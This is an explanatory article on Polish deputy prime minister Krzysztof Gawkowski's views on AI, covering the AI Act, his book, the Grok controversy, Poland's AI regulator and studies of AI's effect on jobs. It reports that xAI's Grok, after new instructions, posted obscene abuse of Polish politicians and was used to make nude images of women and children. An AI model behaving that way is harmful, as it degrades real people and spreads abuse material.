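# Krzysztof Gawkowski on AI: risks, regulation, jobs and the power of the United States and China

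## Who is Krzysztof Gawkowski, and where has he set out his views on AI?

Krzysztof Gawkowski (born 1980) is a Polish left-wing politician. Since 13 December 2023 he has been deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs in Donald Tusk's government, which makes him the cabinet member responsible for artificial intelligence (AI). He has discussed AI in interviews and on official visits, and he published a book on it in November 2026. He returns to the questions of how dangerous AI is, how strictly the law should treat it, what it will do to jobs, and how Poland should deal with an industry that American and Chinese companies dominate.

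Gawkowski has been a vice-chairman of the New Left (Nowa Lewica) party since 2021. The party was formed when Spring, a young progressive party, merged with the Democratic Left Alliance, the older social-democratic party in which Gawkowski spent almost twenty years. He entered the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, in 2019 and led the Left's group of deputies there until he joined the cabinet. The Left is a junior partner in Tusk's coalition. Gawkowski shares the rank of deputy prime minister with Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz of the agrarian Polish People's Party and Radosław Sikorski of Tusk's own camp, and no one from his party held a higher post when the government took office. He speaks as a party politician, as head of a ministry and as a member of a government led by people to his right, so a statement he makes in one capacity does not automatically hold for the others.

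One government created the ministry in 2015, another dissolved it in 2020, and it returned in May 2023, half a year before Gawkowski took it over. It is responsible for AI policy, cybersecurity and digital public services, including mObywatel, the app in which Poles carry their official documents. It has also paid for PLLuM, a family of Polish-language AI models. The main body of AI law comes from the European Union, so the ministry does not control it.

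### The AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. As an EU regulation, it binds companies in Poland directly, without a Polish law repeating its rules. The Polish government chooses the authorities that will supervise it in Poland, and argues and votes in Brussels when the EU amends it.

The Act attaches duties to uses of AI more than to the technology as such. The same language model can therefore face light rules in one product and heavy ones in another. There are four levels:

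| Level of risk | Example | What the Act requires | Start date in the original law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring: rating people by their behaviour and penalising them for it in unrelated parts of life | Nobody may do it | 2 February 2025 |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, sound data, records, human oversight | 2 August 2026 |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | People must learn that they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
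| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties | None |

The second row matters most for the arguments about regulation. Under the Act, a high-risk system is one used where errors can seriously harm people, as in hiring or access to public services. The Act also has rules, separate from the four levels, for general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Those rules began to apply in August 2025.

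For ordinary users, the visible change came on 2 August 2026. Przemysław Pająk, a columnist for the Polish technology site Spider's Web, set out the new duties the next day in *AI Act wszedł w życie. Chiny i prawnicy dziękują* ("The AI Act has taken effect. China and the lawyers say thank you", 2026). Any company that operates in Europe, wherever it is based, must now label AI-generated content, tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, and mark deepfakes, meaning realistic audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. The maximum penalty for breaching these duties is 3% of annual turnover. Pająk gives the figure as 7%, which is the Act's ceiling for banned practices.

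In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a package to simplify and postpone parts of the Act, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were running late. The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until those standards existed, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It also wanted to give AI generators already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to their output. It left the bans unchanged. These are the dates the Commission first proposed, before the European Parliament and the member states had negotiated over them.

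Pająk's column is also typical of the criticism that any Polish minister who defends the Act has to answer. He fully supports the labelling rules because, he says, deepfakes ruin people's lives and bots posing as humans poison public debate. But he objects that Europe is regulating a market it does not control, since it has no language model or cloud provider that can compete with the American ones. He thinks domestic firms will bear the cost, paying for audits and lawyers when they could have been putting AI to use. He cites a 2026 labour-market survey in which 42.2% of Polish companies said they used automation or AI, but only 12.2% used it widely. The survey cannot show that the Act caused this gap, because the duties he was writing about were only one day old.

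### Interviews, speeches, statements and a book

Gawkowski has not set out a policy on AI in any single document. His views are spread across radio and press interviews, speeches, statements from his ministry, social media and books, and these sources are not equally reliable.

Radio remarks are the weakest evidence of Gawkowski's settled views, because the interviewer picks the subject, the answer has to fit into half a minute, and a striking figure or comparison may be only what came to mind. They do show what he says without a script, and a remark he repeats over months to different interviewers starts to count as a view. Comments made on ministerial visits are similarly weak evidence. In July 2026 he visited the town hall in Międzyzdroje, a resort on the Baltic coast, to see how a newly introduced management system was working. netTG.pl's *Gawkowski*, an item on a mining newspaper's site,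 reported his comments with the headline claim that AI will make an official's work five times shorter. A minister is unlikely to play down a system he has come to see, so a figure from such a visit needs a measurement to support it before anyone relies on it.

The wording of Gawkowski's prepared speeches is deliberate. Officials have usually reviewed them, and when he gives one as minister, it commits the government to positions that opponents can later hold against him. But a speech may also reflect coalition compromises or a department's habits, so it can be unclear which opinions are his own. This applies even more to ministry press releases and his deputies' statements, which are evidence of what the ministry is doing and only indirectly of what he thinks.

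A book should carry the most weight as a record of Gawkowski's own thinking, because he had the time and space to develop his arguments and could correct them before publishing under his own name. But it is not government policy, and where it conflicts with a bill he has proposed or a vote he has cast, the bill or vote is a better guide to what he will do.

### *Niewidzialna rewolucja*

The book is *Niewidzialna rewolucja. Jak AI przejmuje świat* ("The Invisible Revolution. How AI Is Taking Over the World"). Helion, a Polish publisher, released it on 12 November 2026. Helion also published his *Cyberkolonializm* in 2018, so he was writing about technology before he became a minister. He trained in political science rather than technology, with a doctoral thesis on electoral law for local government, and has taught administrative law. His background suggests a politician's book about what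 AI does to a society and a state, and descriptions of the book support this.

The fullest list of the book's contents appears in *Donald Tusk zaczytany w książce Krzysztofa Gawkowskiego*, a light item in the tabloid Super Express on 4 December 2026. It says the book begins with the origins and foundations of AI, then covers its use in health care, public administration, infrastructure, the economy and geopolitics. Later topics are ethics, power, information security, the future of the labour market, and who makes the algorithms, who controls them and who bears the consequences. The list reads like a publisher's blurb. An earlier piece in the same paper, *Krzysztof Gawkowski napisał książkę o AI*, from 18 November, describes the book's scope in nearly the same words that Spider's Web had used the day before, which suggests that both drew on promotional copy. The list is probably a sound guide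 to what the book covers, but it is of little use for judging the book's quality.

The book's title states its main thesis: AI is already taking over decisions and functions across society, largely out of sight. While promoting the book, he concluded that AI should be a person's tool and not an "invisible decision-maker" about that person's life. The word "invisible", which appears in both the title and the remark, shifts attention from robots and spectacular accidents to software that sorts, ranks and recommends without anyone noticing. The AI Act's high-risk category covers roughly the same kind of software.

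It is harder to tell how alarmed the book is meant to sound. Super Express promises an account free of technological exaggeration and needless drama. That fits oddly with the subtitle about AI taking over the world. It also fits oddly with Gawkowski's own social media pitch, quoted by Super Express, that readers will find out "how artificial intelligence seduces us" in love, in joy and in life generally. The pitch is promotional and should not count as a claim about what AI can do.

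The publisher's free excerpt affected the book's reputation more than the launch did, mostly for the worse. It contains the introduction and some later pages, including the opening of a chapter called "Odwieczne marzenie o stworzeniu" ("The Age-Old Dream of Creation"). Christopher Keruac, a programmer, drew attention to that opening on X, writing that everyone was arguing about whether AI had written the introduction while the real gold lay further on. On 17 November Bogdan Stech took up the point in Spider's Web's *Wicepremier napisał książkę o AI* (2026), with a headline about Alan Turing and the Polish logicians turning in their graves.

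Stech objects to the sentence in which the minister says that artificial intelligence "did not come from the deliberations of scientists" and that no twentieth-century science fiction writer invented it either. He calls this historically inaccurate, "to put it mildly", and accuses the minister of stretching the facts to fit a thesis. He replies that modern AI grew directly out of work in mathematics and logic, some of it Polish. He names two members of the Lwów–Warsaw School, a circle of philosophers and logicians active mainly between the world wars. Jan Łukasiewicz developed many-valued logic, in which a statement can be something other than true or false, and Alfred Tarski worked on semantics, the theory of how formal sentences relate to what they describe. Stech says their work supplied tools that the designers of programming languages and early AI systems could not have done without.

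Gawkowski's fuller argument is less crude than that sentence on its own. He writes that the concept of something like AI existed before people believed it was possible or could even have guessed at it. People were obsessed with making a reflection of themselves, a better and more durable human, perhaps an endless one, that would surpass them yet still give them hope of a longer life or even immortality. He concludes that the project was less technological than "spiritual".

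So the passage is about a wish, and read that way it is reasonable. Histories of AI commonly start with ancient myths of artificial beings, long before anyone could build one. Few people would have objected if he had written that the dream of artificial intelligence did not begin with scientists.

But he did not write that, and the rest of the paragraph never mentions that researchers turned the dream into a discipline. The passage is also inconsistent, since it denies that anyone could have guessed at such a thing and then says that the concept already existed. Even the early history fits his account badly. Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages and Gottfried Leibniz in the seventeenth century, whom historians often count among the forerunners, were scholars deliberately trying to turn reasoning into a procedure. In *Gdzie jesteś, HAL?*, an essay in a Polish philosophy journal, Jarek Gryz (2013)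 describes the field itself as a science that began in the last century, rested on the thesis that the mind is a computer, and attracted some of the best minds in mathematics and economics. The context shows what Gawkowski was trying to say, but his sentence is still false.

Stech slightly overstates Poland's role in one of his own historical examples. Many-valued logic is less closely linked to early AI than he implies, and a better example would have been Łukasiewicz's bracket-free notation for formulas, which programmers still know as Polish notation. The mistake is also particularly awkward for Gawkowski, because he is the minister responsible for Polish AI and he left out a part of AI's history to which Poles contributed.

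The other charge is that AI wrote the introduction. Spider's Web reports that readers alleged this online, but offers no evidence for it. Super Express quoted Gawkowski on the book the day after that article and again on 4 December, when he had given Tusk a signed copy in the Sejm and said he hoped for a review. He doesn't address the allegation in either quotation.

A suspicious style proves little here. Rzeczpospolita's *Pisarze tracą kontrakty przez sztuczną inteligencję. Nie ma pewnych dowodów* (2026) reported in October that writers have lost contracts and places in competitions because of programs that claim to detect machine-written text, and those programs make mistakes too. Polish readers also had a recent reason to be alert. In August Tusk's new commissioner for promoting Poland abroad resigned, less than a month after her appointment, over an error-filled report that critics accused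 her of producing with AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Kolejna praca Mróz-Gorgoń na celowniku. Kilkanaście fikcyjnych źródeł już w bibliografii* (2026) found more than ten nonexistent sources in the bibliography of another paper she had co-written. The accusers whom Spider's Web mentions have produced no comparable, checkable evidence from Gawkowski's introduction.

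## What dangers does he see in AI, and how would he regulate it?

Gawkowski's late-2026 remark about an "invisible decision-maker" is a single sentence, and Super Express printed it without any example of such a decision. In office he has been much more specific about a different danger, the content that chatbots and social media platforms show people.

He has described algorithm-driven hate speech more concretely than any other AI danger. In July 2025 he blamed a named company owner for it, complained to the European Commission and threatened to block a platform. He is next most concrete about harm to children, although much of what he says about it concerns the internet in general. Deepfakes overlap with both, but it was his deputy who signed the ministry's formal complaint about AI-made political videos. Algorithms that make decisions about people come up mainly in the book and its promotion.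 He is vaguest about cyberattacks, even though he is the minister in charge of cybersecurity. Super Express lists the subject among the book's themes but reports no argument of his about how AI changes it.

In his reported comments on Grok, Poland's AI law and his book, Gawkowski does not discuss people losing control of advanced AI or AI causing a catastrophe. He came closest in a radio interview on 9 July 2025, when he said that looking away "is a mistake that may cost humanity in the future". But Polskie Radio's *Poland to seek EU action against Musk* (2025) makes clear that he was talking about hate speech.

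Pamela Krzypkowska ran the research and innovation department in Gawkowski's ministry before parliament put her in charge of Poland's new AI regulator. In Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), she called talk of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) taking control a clear case of anthropomorphism, because people write today's agents. Gawkowski may not share her view. Her argument is weak, because the models inside those agents learn most of their behaviour in training, and their makers can't always predict it.

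### Grok and the Polish politicians

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and it replies publicly to users' questions on X, Musk's social network. On 8 July 2025 it started answering Polish users' questions about politicians, from both the government and the opposition, with obscene abuse. One reply called Tusk a "traitor who sold Poland to Germany", along with much cruder things, and had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk's Grok chatbot* (2025). Another said that Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from the opposition party Law and Justice, had got rich on EU funds along with his party. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* also reports offensive replies about that party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and about Pope John Paul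 II.

The likely cause was a set of new instructions xAI had given Grok the weekend before, which told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. When a Polish fact-checker questioned the chatbot, it replied that the update had made it more right-wing. A chatbot's account of its own settings is poor evidence, but this one is consistent with the instructions. xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to stop hate speech before Grok published it.

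Gawkowski responded the next day on RMF FM, a private radio station. He spoke of "a higher level of hate speech, driven by algorithms" and said that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." He blamed Musk for lifting Grok's restrictions. According to CE Report's *Poland Warns X Over AI Remarks*, he also said that AI models without ethical principles violate "technological sovereignty". This last point is hard to follow, because sovereignty is about who controls a system, and Poland would depend on xAI just as much if Grok had ethical principles.

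He sent his complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty. He asked the Commission to investigate a suspected breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms must deal with illegal content and with risks to society. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes his letter as also asking the Commission "to take all necessary measures to prevent further abuses". The Commission, rather than national governments, polices how the very largest platforms manage such risks, so Warsaw could not have fined X under those provisions itself.

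Gawkowski's threat to block X was weaker. He said that Poland had mechanisms to stop the site from operating, and that all options should be on the table if AI could not keep to ethical standards. It is unclear which mechanism he had in mind. Ethical standards are also not a legal test, and crude abuse of a prime minister may be lawful.

### Does free speech belong only to humans?

Index on Censorship (2025), a free-expression group, opened an article on responsibility for AI-generated content with Gawkowski's line, which has some merit. A chatbot has no opinions to suppress and suffers nothing when its maker changes its instructions, and forcing xAI to restore a filter silences no Polish citizen. Gawkowski also paid attention to the person behind the program, as Dominika Bychawska-Siniarska and Maciej Nowicki of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights would want. In *„Gdy mówimy, że AI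 coś zrobiła, zagraża to naszym prawom”. Eksperci alarmują* (2026), they point out that a hammer is not responsible when a person hits someone with it.

But the principle that free speech is for humans justifies less than he wants it to. People asked Grok the questions and other people read the replies, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects receiving information as well as imparting it. Taken literally, his principle would also let a government order a chatbot to stop criticising ministers, since the chatbot has no rights to infringe. That worry is plausible because the most prominent target of the abuse was the head of Gawkowski's own government. Nor does the principle justify blocking X, which would have cut off every Polish person who uses it in order to stop one program.

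Musk and his supporters make the censorship charge more broadly. The European Conservative's *EU Commission Wants To Have a Word with Musk Over 'Antisemitic' AI* portrays EU action against X as punishment for refusing to restrict its users. It repeats Musk's claim that the Commission offered X a secret deal under which it would censor quietly and pay no fine, but gives no evidence beyond his word. Gawkowski came nearest to a reply with his line about humans and machines, which answers the charge only if the remedy is narrow and aimed at the chatbot.

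Very little came of the complaint about the Polish posts. Poland did not block X. In November 2025 a Commission representative called Grok's output "appalling" and said officials were in touch with xAI, according to *EU raises concerns over Grok and hate speech* (Combs, 2025). The Commission fined X €120 million late that year, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. But that case had started two years earlier, and regulators objected, among other things, to X's blue checkmarks as deceptive design, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). X is contesting the fine in court with the support of the US government.

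A formal investigation into Grok did open on 26 January 2026, but for a different reason. People had been using the chatbot to produce nude images of women and children, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026). The investigation still had no outcome by early December 2026.

Gawkowski was right to ask the Commission to look at Grok. The law requires a platform of X's size to identify and reduce the risks its services create. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", yet users went on to generate and share at least 23,000 such images with Grok. Gawkowski made his request six months before that scandal, although his complaint was about insults to politicians,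 a much lesser harm.

### Videos for leaving the EU, and the power to block

In December 2025 the ministry contacted the Commission again, this time about AI-generated videos on the Polish part of TikTok that urged Poland to leave the European Union. The letter, dated 29 December, came from deputy minister Dariusz Standerski, not Gawkowski. In *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*, Standerski (2025) said the videos showed signs of a coordinated disinformation campaign. He asked the Commission to open proceedings, make TikTok report on the scale of the material, and consider interim measures against its further spread.

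There is a good case for acting against a network of fake people posing as ordinary voters. But the letter describes the content to be limited as AI-generated material "encouraging the withdrawal" of Poland from the EU. Wanting to leave the EU is a lawful opinion, and people may use AI to express it sincerely. A request aimed at undisclosed fakes and coordinated accounts, whatever they argued for, would have been much easier to defend. The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerns how the feed leads users down "rabbit holes", and nothing links it to the Polish letter.

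In both cases, Poland turned to Brussels partly because it had no working domestic system for enforcing the Digital Services Act. Gawkowski wanted to create one. After people used Grok to undress others in photographs, he urged President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, to sign a bill that would have let officials order the blocking of content linked to 27 prohibited acts. Polskie Radio lists examples such as criminal threats, incitement to suicide and praise of paedophilia. A call to leave the EU would not fit those examples, and a vulgar insult to a politician probably wouldn't either, so the bill would have done little about the two cases he and his ministry had complained of.

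Opponents called the bill state censorship. Civil-society supporters replied in ngo.pl's *Brief o polskim wdrożeniu aktu o usłuchach cyfrowych* (2026), published on 5 January, that without the law Polish users had no way to assert their rights in disputes with the big platforms. That is a fair point, which opponents often overlook, because platforms also remove lawful posts and users need someone to appeal to. Nawrocki vetoed the bill that month.

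President Nawrocki vetoed the earlier bill's successor on 13 November 2026. In Rzeczpospolita's *Gawkowski nie zostawił suchej nitki na Nawrockim* (2026), a furious Gawkowski says the president may have vetoed a bill but "has not vetoed the problem", issues what he calls a public indictment, and holds Nawrocki responsible for every child who comes to harm. He promised another bill. His emphasis on children is understandable after Grok, but it doesn't answer the objection to the earlier bill, which was to giving officials the power to block content, not to removing child abuse.

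### The AI Act: protection, or a burden?

Gawkowski has been calmer and less revealing about the AI Act. When Nawrocki signed Poland's law to enforce the Act in July 2026, Gawkowski called the law an important step for AI in Poland. He said it created good conditions for developing the technology and made its users safer, according to netTG.pl's *AI pod kontrolą i z zielonym światłem dla biznesu* (2026). In the quoted statement, he did not describe the European rules as a model for the world or as a burden to be lightened. He treated safety and growth as goals that go together, as ministers commonly do on such occasions, and did not address what to do when the two conflict.

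We learn little more about Gawkowski's views from Poland's presidency of the Council of the EU, from January to June 2025. He chaired the meetings of digital ministers, but a chair's job is to broker agreement. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules, only in November, when Denmark held the presidency.

Standerski has spoken for the ministry on postponement. According to a summary of his interview in Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026), he argues that nobody can demand that companies fully comply with complicated duties while the Commission has still not issued guidelines. This is a reasonable argument about timing, and it does not imply that the duties are wrong. Gawkowski may well agree, since Standerski handles AI for him, but his own words on the delay are missing from the debate.

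### Poland's AI law

The Polish law creates the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, from its Polish initials), which enforces the AI Act in Poland. Most of the law took effect on 11 August 2026. The provisions on inspections, proceedings and penalties followed at the end of October, and since 28 October people and companies have been able to file formal complaints about AI systems they believe break the rules. The first complaints were reaching Krzypkowska a month before that.

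All this came after August 2025, the AI Act's deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that Krzypkowska told senators her first inspections would cover software that assesses employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people. The EU had banned emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions, from February 2025. For more than a year and a half after that, Poland had no specialised regulator able to enforce the ban. During that time Gawkowski threatened Musk over a chatbot's offensive replies. The ban on undressing apps started to apply only in December 2026.

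The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September, with the Senate's consent, for a five-year term. She wants to begin with the labelling of deepfakes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). At her Senate hearing, civil-society representatives asked about the regulator's independence. Their concern was reasonable, because she came from Gawkowski's ministry, which also provides the commission's administrative support. But parliament, not the minister, chooses the chair, and the law requires the commission's staff to act independently when they enforce it. The main test of that independence will come when somebody complains about a government system.

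The law offers businesses a sandbox, a controlled setting in which they can test AI systems. It is free for small and medium-sized firms, and Standerski says it can include exemptions from some rules. He and Gawkowski presented the sandbox together at a press conference on 27 July, covered in Polskie Radio's *Poland to launch AI testing 'sandbox'* (2026).

The other is less glamorous but may matter more. It lets a company describe a system it has built or is planning, give its own reading of the law, and ask the commission whether that reading is right. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it doesn't answer in time, the company's reading stands. Gabriela Bar, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Rzeczpospolita that this could be one of the most practical instruments in the whole law, because the usual problem with the AI Act is uncertainty about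 how a very general provision applies to a particular product. She also expects the published opinions to guide other firms. She doesn't dwell on the risk that an understaffed commission could approve a bad reading by missing the deadline.

### Too much regulation, or too little?

Businesses complain that Europe makes AI expensive before it has much AI of its own. Rzeczpospolita's *Gigantyczne kary dla big techów. UE hamuje rozwój AI* (2026) reports that European courts and regulators have fined the largest technology companies the equivalent of more than 13 billion złoty since 2022, and that experts think strict rules are raising development costs. In a survey by Intrum, a debt-collection company, only 36% of European firms said they knew the new rules well. The survey is more useful here than the fines, because most of the fines were about data used to train models and none involved the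 high-risk duties that the omnibus would delay. A small firm that does not understand the rules will either pay a lawyer or drop the project, which was also the core of Pająk's criticism in Spider's Web.

Gawkowski's answer is the Polish law, with its free sandbox and advance opinions. This is a decent way to address companies' uncertainty about their duties, but it does nothing about the cost of duties they already understand.

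Michał Panek, by contrast, thinks the rules are too weak. In naTemat's *AI Act każe maszynie się przedstawić*, written on the day the labelling duties began, he called the Act barely intrusive and disappointing. He would put more pressure on the companies whose tools make deepfakes, since there are fewer of them than there are users, and have platforms let people filter such material out. Labels have a limited effect because people running disinformation campaigns are the least likely to apply them. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions at all when it has not vigorously enforced the ones it has, a criticism that bears more directly on Gawkowski's record.

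Digital-rights campaigners object most strongly to the delay. Under the Commission's proposal, job applicants could wait up to sixteen months longer for the high-risk duties to protect them from the kind of "invisible decision-maker" Gawkowski warns about. European data-protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by machine, but it helps much less when a program ranks the candidates and a recruiter approves the list with little scrutiny. Companies want the extra time because, as Standerski points out, guidelines are missing. Gawkowski has no recorded response to the concern about applicants.

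## What does he say AI will do to jobs?

Gawkowski's most concrete statement about AI's effect on the number of jobs came on 20 July 2026, during a visit to Międzyzdroje. He said that the town's new AI system, ExtrAct, would shorten an official's work "five times on average". He said the town hall had needed five people in a month to handle notarial deeds and now needs one. The fullest account of the visit is a Polish Press Agency report in Rzeczpospolita, *Nowe rozwiązanie w polskich urzędach. „Pięciokrotnie skróci pracę urzędnika”* (2026).

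He said the town could "move" some officials to other tasks, which would then also get done sooner. He did not say the other four would lose their jobs.

### What ExtrAct does

Polish municipalities collect property tax, so town hall staff have to work out who owns what from notarial deeds, land and mortgage registers, and records of land, buildings and flats. Some of the deeds in Międzyzdroje run to dozens of pages. Staff scan a document, and ExtrAct summarises the most important details. The mayor, Mateusz Bobek, said that work that used to take several hours by hand now takes a few minutes.

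The IDEAS research institute built the system, called ExtrAct. The ministries of digital affairs and defence set up IDEAS, according to an official answer to the Sejm, and Gawkowski's ministry funds it. Międzyzdroje was the first municipality to try ExtrAct. When Gawkowski visited, the town had been testing it for seven months, and it was still a trial version meant to show that the idea works. The town pays about 20,000 zł a year for it, and seven employees use it.

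Gawkowski wants smaller municipalities to have it as well as the big cities. He called it universal and scalable, described the fees as "symbolic", and said the government would encourage local authorities to adopt such tools but would not force them. He also expects IDEAS to sell its AI projects. He wants them to belong to the state and cost much less than commercial products, but said the institute also needs income. His ministry plans to spend about 30 million zł a year on AI in public administration.

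### Is the work really five times shorter?

Neither IDEAS nor the municipality appears to have published an evaluation. The figure therefore relies on a statement by a minister whose department funds the institute that built the system.

The figure could be right, since language models are good at finding a few facts in a long document. The mayor's "hours to minutes" would be an even larger gain, but the two claims are consistent if Bobek meant only the reading and Gawkowski meant the whole job, which also includes scanning the deed, checking the summary and updating the tax record. Gawkowski's figure is also consistent with there being seven users, since each of them may spend only part of the week on deeds. A proper evaluation would time the whole job before and after, and count mistakes, because a wrong floor area means a wrong tax bill. Bobek said that his staff now trust the system,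 which is good news only if the system is accurate, because people who trust a program check it less.

Even if the figure is right for deeds, it is wrong for "an official's work" in general. If staff spend a share *p* of their time on deeds, and deeds now take a fifth as long, the office frees *p* × (1 − 1/5) of its time. The table applies this formula to an imaginary office with 25 full-time staff.

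| Share of staff time spent on deeds (illustration) | Share of all staff time freed | Equivalent in full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 16% | 4 |
| 60% | 48% | 12 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 |

The second row matches Gawkowski's own example. The number of people needed for deeds falls from five to one, but the whole office still needs 21 people instead of 25, a reduction of about a sixth. An office would get the full fivefold gain only if it did nothing but deeds.

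Bobek said the town chose this tool because it has so many deeds to process. A rural municipality where few properties change hands would be closer to the first row, so ExtrAct may be less useful there, even if it can run anywhere. The annual fee is low enough that this may not matter much. It is a little over a third of a year's pay at the 2026 minimum wage, and freeing about a third of one clerk's time would cover it. This excludes what the state spent developing the system.

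### Moved, or not replaced?

Gawkowski cannot promise that the freed staff will stay, because the mayor employs them and has to pay them from the town's budget. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy wzrost produktywności firm dzięki AI ograniczy zatrudnienie?* (2026) argues that AI's effect on employment depends mostly on how far higher productivity leads to more demand and business. A company that lowers its prices can win customers and keep its staff busy, but a town hall can't attract more deeds by processing them faster. Its clerks keep their jobs only if the town has other work for them and is willing to pay for it.

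Some offices have large backlogs that freed clerks could work through, at least until they ran out. In September 2021, Kraków had about 110,000 documents waiting to be entered in its land and building records, according to slides by Michalik and Łacic in *Elementy sztucznej inteligencji w administracji*. But Kraków is a poor guide to Międzyzdroje, because large cities keep these records themselves, while counties keep them for small towns.

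Demography gives Gawkowski better support. Ignacy Święcicki of the Polish Economic Institute, a state think tank, told TVP Info that by 2035 Poland may have as many as 12.5% fewer workers than in 2024. An office that cannot find recruits has good reason to automate and little reason to dismiss anyone. But the number of jobs could still fall without dismissals. Some of the officials Bobek has to retrain have worked in administration for 30 or 40 years, and when they retire, the town can leave their posts empty. There would then be fewer jobs for people looking for work.

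### How exposed are Polish workers?

The most detailed Polish figures come from a study that Gawkowski's ministry paid for. NASK, a state research institute, carried it out with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. In *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy*, Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) measure occupational exposure, the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks of a job. Exposure does not mean that the job will be lost. They estimate what generative AI could do with each task in an occupation, combine the results into a score, and use Poland's labour force survey to count how many people work in occupations at each level of exposure.

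By this measure, 5.08 million jobs, or 30.3% of the total, are exposed to some extent. AI could automate or change most of the duties in the most exposed group, which has about 817,500 jobs. Office clerks hold roughly 597,000 of these, or nearly three-quarters.

The Polish Economic Institute had used a different method the year before. In *AI na polskim rynku pracy*, Korgul, Witczak and Święcicki (2024) scored 121 Polish occupational groups using an American index, which measures how closely the abilities an occupation requires overlap with what AI can do. They then counted the people working in the 20 highest-scoring groups.

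| | Troszyński and colleagues | Korgul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the study counts | Everyone in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI | Everyone in the 20 most exposed occupational groups |
| Total | 5.08 million | 3.68 million |
| Women | 3.02 million (39.1% of working women) | 2.16 million (28%) |
| Men | 2.05 million (22.8% of working men) | 1.53 million (17%) |

The totals measure different things. The Institute's figure covers only its top 20 occupations, and a top 30 would have produced a bigger number. The studies also differ on who is most exposed. The Institute's top 20 are mainly specialist jobs, such as lawyer, financier and programmer, and 82% of the people in them have a degree. A lawyer may well earn more with AI's help, which is why Korgul and colleagues warn readers not to treat 3.68 million as the number of jobs AI will replace.

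Both studies find a large gap between women and men, which makes the finding more believable. The gap is widest at the highest level of risk. In the NASK study, 7.9% of working women are in the most exposed group, compared with 2.3% of working men. Gawkowski's example from Międzyzdroje is therefore highly relevant, since reading documents and copying data from them is typical clerical work.

The exposure scores are probably too low by now, because they reflect what AI could do by early 2025. The study's figures on actual use date from December 2024, when only 9.4% of workers said their workplace had introduced generative AI. By June 2026 half of firms were planning smaller teams, and employers were increasingly choosing AI over new staff, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Lepiej wdrożyć AI czy zatrudnić człowieka. Firmy coraz częściej wybierają technologię* (2026). These plans may not lead to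 dismissals, but they suggest which way employment is heading, which exposure scores alone cannot show.

Izabela Grabowska, a professor at Kozminski University in Warsaw, expects the first effects to appear in hiring. In Rzeczpospolita's *Za chwilę nie będzie gdzie zdobyć doświadczenia* (2026), an interview from 6 December, she says that firms may cut recruitment and leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone, and that young people may lose the chance to get their first work experience. She points out that if five people can do the work of ten, an occupation can survive but lose half its jobs. She lists document processing in administration first among the types of work exposed to AI.

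Her team has also simulated the Polish labour market up to 2060. In the simulation, faster AI and automation reduce the number of unfilled jobs in that year from about 1.24 million to 301,000, but raise the number of people who are unemployed or working below their qualifications from 924,000 to 1.3 million. Nobody can forecast AI 34 years ahead, so the exact figures are much less useful than the pattern, which shows how a labour shortage and wasted skills can exist together. A shrinking workforce is the best argument for Gawkowski's optimism, but it would not automatically protect the people whose skills AI makes less valuable.

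Grabowska's warning about beginners applies to ExtrAct too. A clerk who has read hundreds of deeds will probably notice when a summary looks wrong, but someone who starts once ExtrAct is in use may never read enough deeds to learn to do this.

### What is left-wing about his position?

The most left-wing element of Gawkowski's reported remarks in Międzyzdroje is state ownership of the software, which he wants the state to offer below the market price. He talks about moving staff, not dismissing them. He does not discuss who should benefit from the time saved, nor does he mention retraining, shorter hours, consultation with trade unions or taxing the gains from automation. He may have views on these things that he did not include in a short comment after a meeting. Super Express does not report what his book argues about the labour market.

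His party and the labour minister, Agnieszka Dziemianowicz-Bąk, also of the Left, have been more specific about work in general. Before the 2023 election the Left promised a 35-hour week and a ban on unpaid internships (Notes from Poland, *Polish left pledges 35 hour working week*, 2023). In April 2025 the government announced a national pilot of shorter working hours without a pay cut, run by the Ministry of Family, Labour and Social Policy. Dziemianowicz-Bąk told the Sejm that since 1 January 2026 self-employed people have been able to apply to the National Training Fund, which previously took applications only from employers. The fund can now also pay for training people on civil-law contracts, who lack the full protection of employment law. These policies are hers and the party's, and Gawkowski shares in them as a party leader and a member of the same cabinet.

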